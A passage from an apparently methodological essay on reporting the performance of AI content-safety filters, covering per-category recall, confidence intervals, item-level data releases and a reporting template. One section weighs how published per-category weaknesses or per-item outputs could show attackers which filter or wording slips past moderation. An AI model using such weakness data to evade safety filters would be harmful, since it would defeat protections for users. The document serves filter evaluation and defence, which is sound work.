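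- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace each published score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a subcategory (which could be a harm category) and a scoring rule. Their public tool builds these records from existing sources, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form.
- *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) asks evaluators to publish each test item with the model's response and score. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

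Item-level data can reveal groups that nobody thought to label. OpenEval's developers searched a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which for puzzles that models tended to get right or wrong together. The resulting clusters matched the answers, with all 240 "sheep" puzzles in one cluster and 326 of the 332 "wolf" puzzles in another. The scores therefore partly measured which animal a model tended to name rather than how well it reasoned. The same analysis of a filter's results might show that it misses a harm mainly in one style of writing.

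Publishers have been slow to provide this kind of detail. Reuel and colleagues say that model cards are widely adopted, but that documentation requiring evaluators to fill in forms by hand has had little uptake. A developer can publish a model card and still leave out most of the results it should contain. Reuel and colleagues' tool covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results, mostly for general-purpose models rather than filters. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Some of that information may exist in places the tool doesn't search, but a reader would have trouble finding it there too.

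Reuel and colleagues also found that developers were the sole source of 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. If this pattern holds for filters, persuading benchmark makers to report results for each category would achieve more than rules that apply only to developers.

### A reporting template

The table lists what a report on a safety filter should contain, and the failure that each item would expose.

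| What to report | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Recall for each category, with support and a confidence interval | The filter misses a rare harm, or the test is too small to tell |
| False-positive rate for each category, including on messages about related harms | The filter gets its recall by flagging too much |
| The threshold for each category, how the developer chose it and on what data | A shared threshold silences one category, or the developer tuned the threshold on the test set |
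| Safe/unsafe recall beside own-category recall | The filter blocks a message but gives it the wrong label |
| Recall on items without a common co-label | The filter notices sexual content but not child exploitation |
| Results for both leaf and parent categories | Good results on firearms hide missed requests about biological weapons |
| The exact averaging formula, with any severity weights and the number of categories | A different formula, rather than a better filter, raised the score |
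| A list of untested categories, and of changed definitions | The policy promises protection that nobody has measured |
| The filter's output on each item, where this is safe | Wrong labels, duplicates and weaknesses within a category |

Some of this takes almost no work. *RePolicy* (2026), which presents a filter for AI agents, gives the formula for its overall score, says that its six benchmarks count equally regardless of size, and explains that it scores an undefined precision or recall as zero. It also keeps the counts of correct and incorrect decisions for auditing. Mo and colleagues also print the formulas for their category scores. Other items take more work, especially labelling every harm in a message, and a small developer might reasonably start with the most severe categories.

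Opitz suggests reporting recall for each class when there are few, and adding the variance across classes to the average when there are many. For safety filters, the variance isn't enough because it doesn't identify the weak category. A separate average for rare categories, such as the Rare-F1 that *Curiosity Meets Cooperation* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses for multi-label classifiers, has the same drawback. In the four-category example, the mean recall of the two rarest categories is 0.50, which matches the recall of neither self-harm nor chemical weapons.

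For that example, the core of the report would look like this:

| Category | Items caught | Recall | 95% interval | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 570 of 600 | 95% | 93–96% | 3.0% |
| Harassment | 285 of 300 | 95% | 92–97% | 1.5% |
| Self-harm | 81 of 90 | 90% | 82–95% | 1.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% | 0.0% |

Readers can see from the interval how noisy a ten-item result is, so the noise is not a good reason to leave the row out, though some publishers may object to printing it. Without the row, readers lose the clearest evidence of a severe failure.

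The noise does matter when people compare reports. Reuel and colleagues' tool flags pairs of results that differ by more than 5%, without allowing for chance. If two evaluators each tested a filter with a true recall of 80% on their own 50 items, their results would differ by more than five percentage points about half the time. Such a rule would raise many false alarms about small categories unless it accounted for the intervals.

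### Could published weaknesses help attackers?

A table of weak categories could also help an adversary find a moderator that seldom flags a particular harm. Hu acknowledges this risk but notes that the models and benchmarks were already public.

How much a published report helps attackers depends on its detail. Recall for each category would mainly help them choose between products, since someone who wants to make a chemical weapon won't switch to fraud because it is easier to get past the filter. Publishing the filter's output on each item is more dangerous because it shows which exact wordings get through. The risk also depends on how freely attackers can test the filter. Anyone can test a downloadable filter thousands of times in private, so publishing its recall reveals little that an attacker couldn't measure. A company that runs its filter on its own servers can limit attempts and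 ban accounts, so publishing recall would tell attackers more that they couldn't easily find out themselves.

Publishers can release some item-level data without the risky text. Hu publishes each item's identifier, label and model outputs, and readers who need the text must get it from the original dataset under that dataset's terms. Readers can recalculate every score from the published data, but withholding the text gives little protection when the original dataset is public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests giving approved researchers verified access or releasing the data after a fixed delay. The paper describes both options as compatible with keeping some test items secret, which also stops developers from training on those items.

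For the most severe harms, a developer could give the full results to independent auditors and publish only whether the filter met its floor. The public statement should still include the floor, the number of test items, the auditor's name and the date. An operator choosing between two filters that both passed couldn't tell which was better. Developers could reduce this problem by showing operators the figures under a confidentiality agreement. Because developers also have an incentive to call embarrassing results too dangerous to publish, the auditor should decide what to withhold.

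The argument for secrecy is weak for most other categories. Low recall on harassment or privacy matters to every operator who relies on the filter, and someone who wants to insult people can find wording that gets past it in a few attempts.

### A headline that includes the worst category

A report can include every category's score and still make the weak ones hard to find. Kang and colleagues publish results for each category, but in a paper with more than 80 tables. One table gives F1 scores for 27 categories based on the EU AI Act. Llama Guard 2 averages 0.478 across them, but its scores range from 0.053 to 0.821, and six are below 0.2. A reader has to search a long row of figures to find those six.

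Reuel and colleagues address this problem by offering two views of the same record. The default view explains in plain language what a benchmark measures and what its main caveat is, and a research view gives the settings and formulas. They chose this design after policy staff told them in interviews that they had little time to piece together technical results.

For a safety filter, the short version could pair the average with the worst category: "Mean recall 73% over four categories; lowest 10%, for chemical weapons (1 of 10 caught)." This fits on one line and needs no severity weights. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) reports a gain that the average alone would hide. Its method lowered average performance on one dataset from 0.78 to 0.77 but raised the lowest accuracy for any target group from 41% (for Black women) to 56% (for Hispanic people). On *HateXplain*,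 the average also fell by one point, while the lowest accuracy rose from 54% to 60%.

The lowest category score tends to exaggerate a weakness when categories are small, so the headline should include the counts. The lowest score can also draw attention to the wrong harm. In the comparison of 14 filters described earlier, Llama Guard 4's lowest recall was on profanity (12.1%), and EthicalEye's was on violence (18.6%). Worst-category recall therefore ranks EthicalEye higher, as overall recall and the macro-average did, although Llama Guard 4 is much better on violence and self-harm.

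A publisher can avoid this by naming the most severe categories before the test and including the lowest recall among them in the headline results. If violence and self-harm were on that list, the lowest recall would be 80.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 18.6% for EthicalEye. People may disagree about which harms belong on the list, but they can see what is on it. They need to agree only on which harms are severe, not on how many times worse one is than another.
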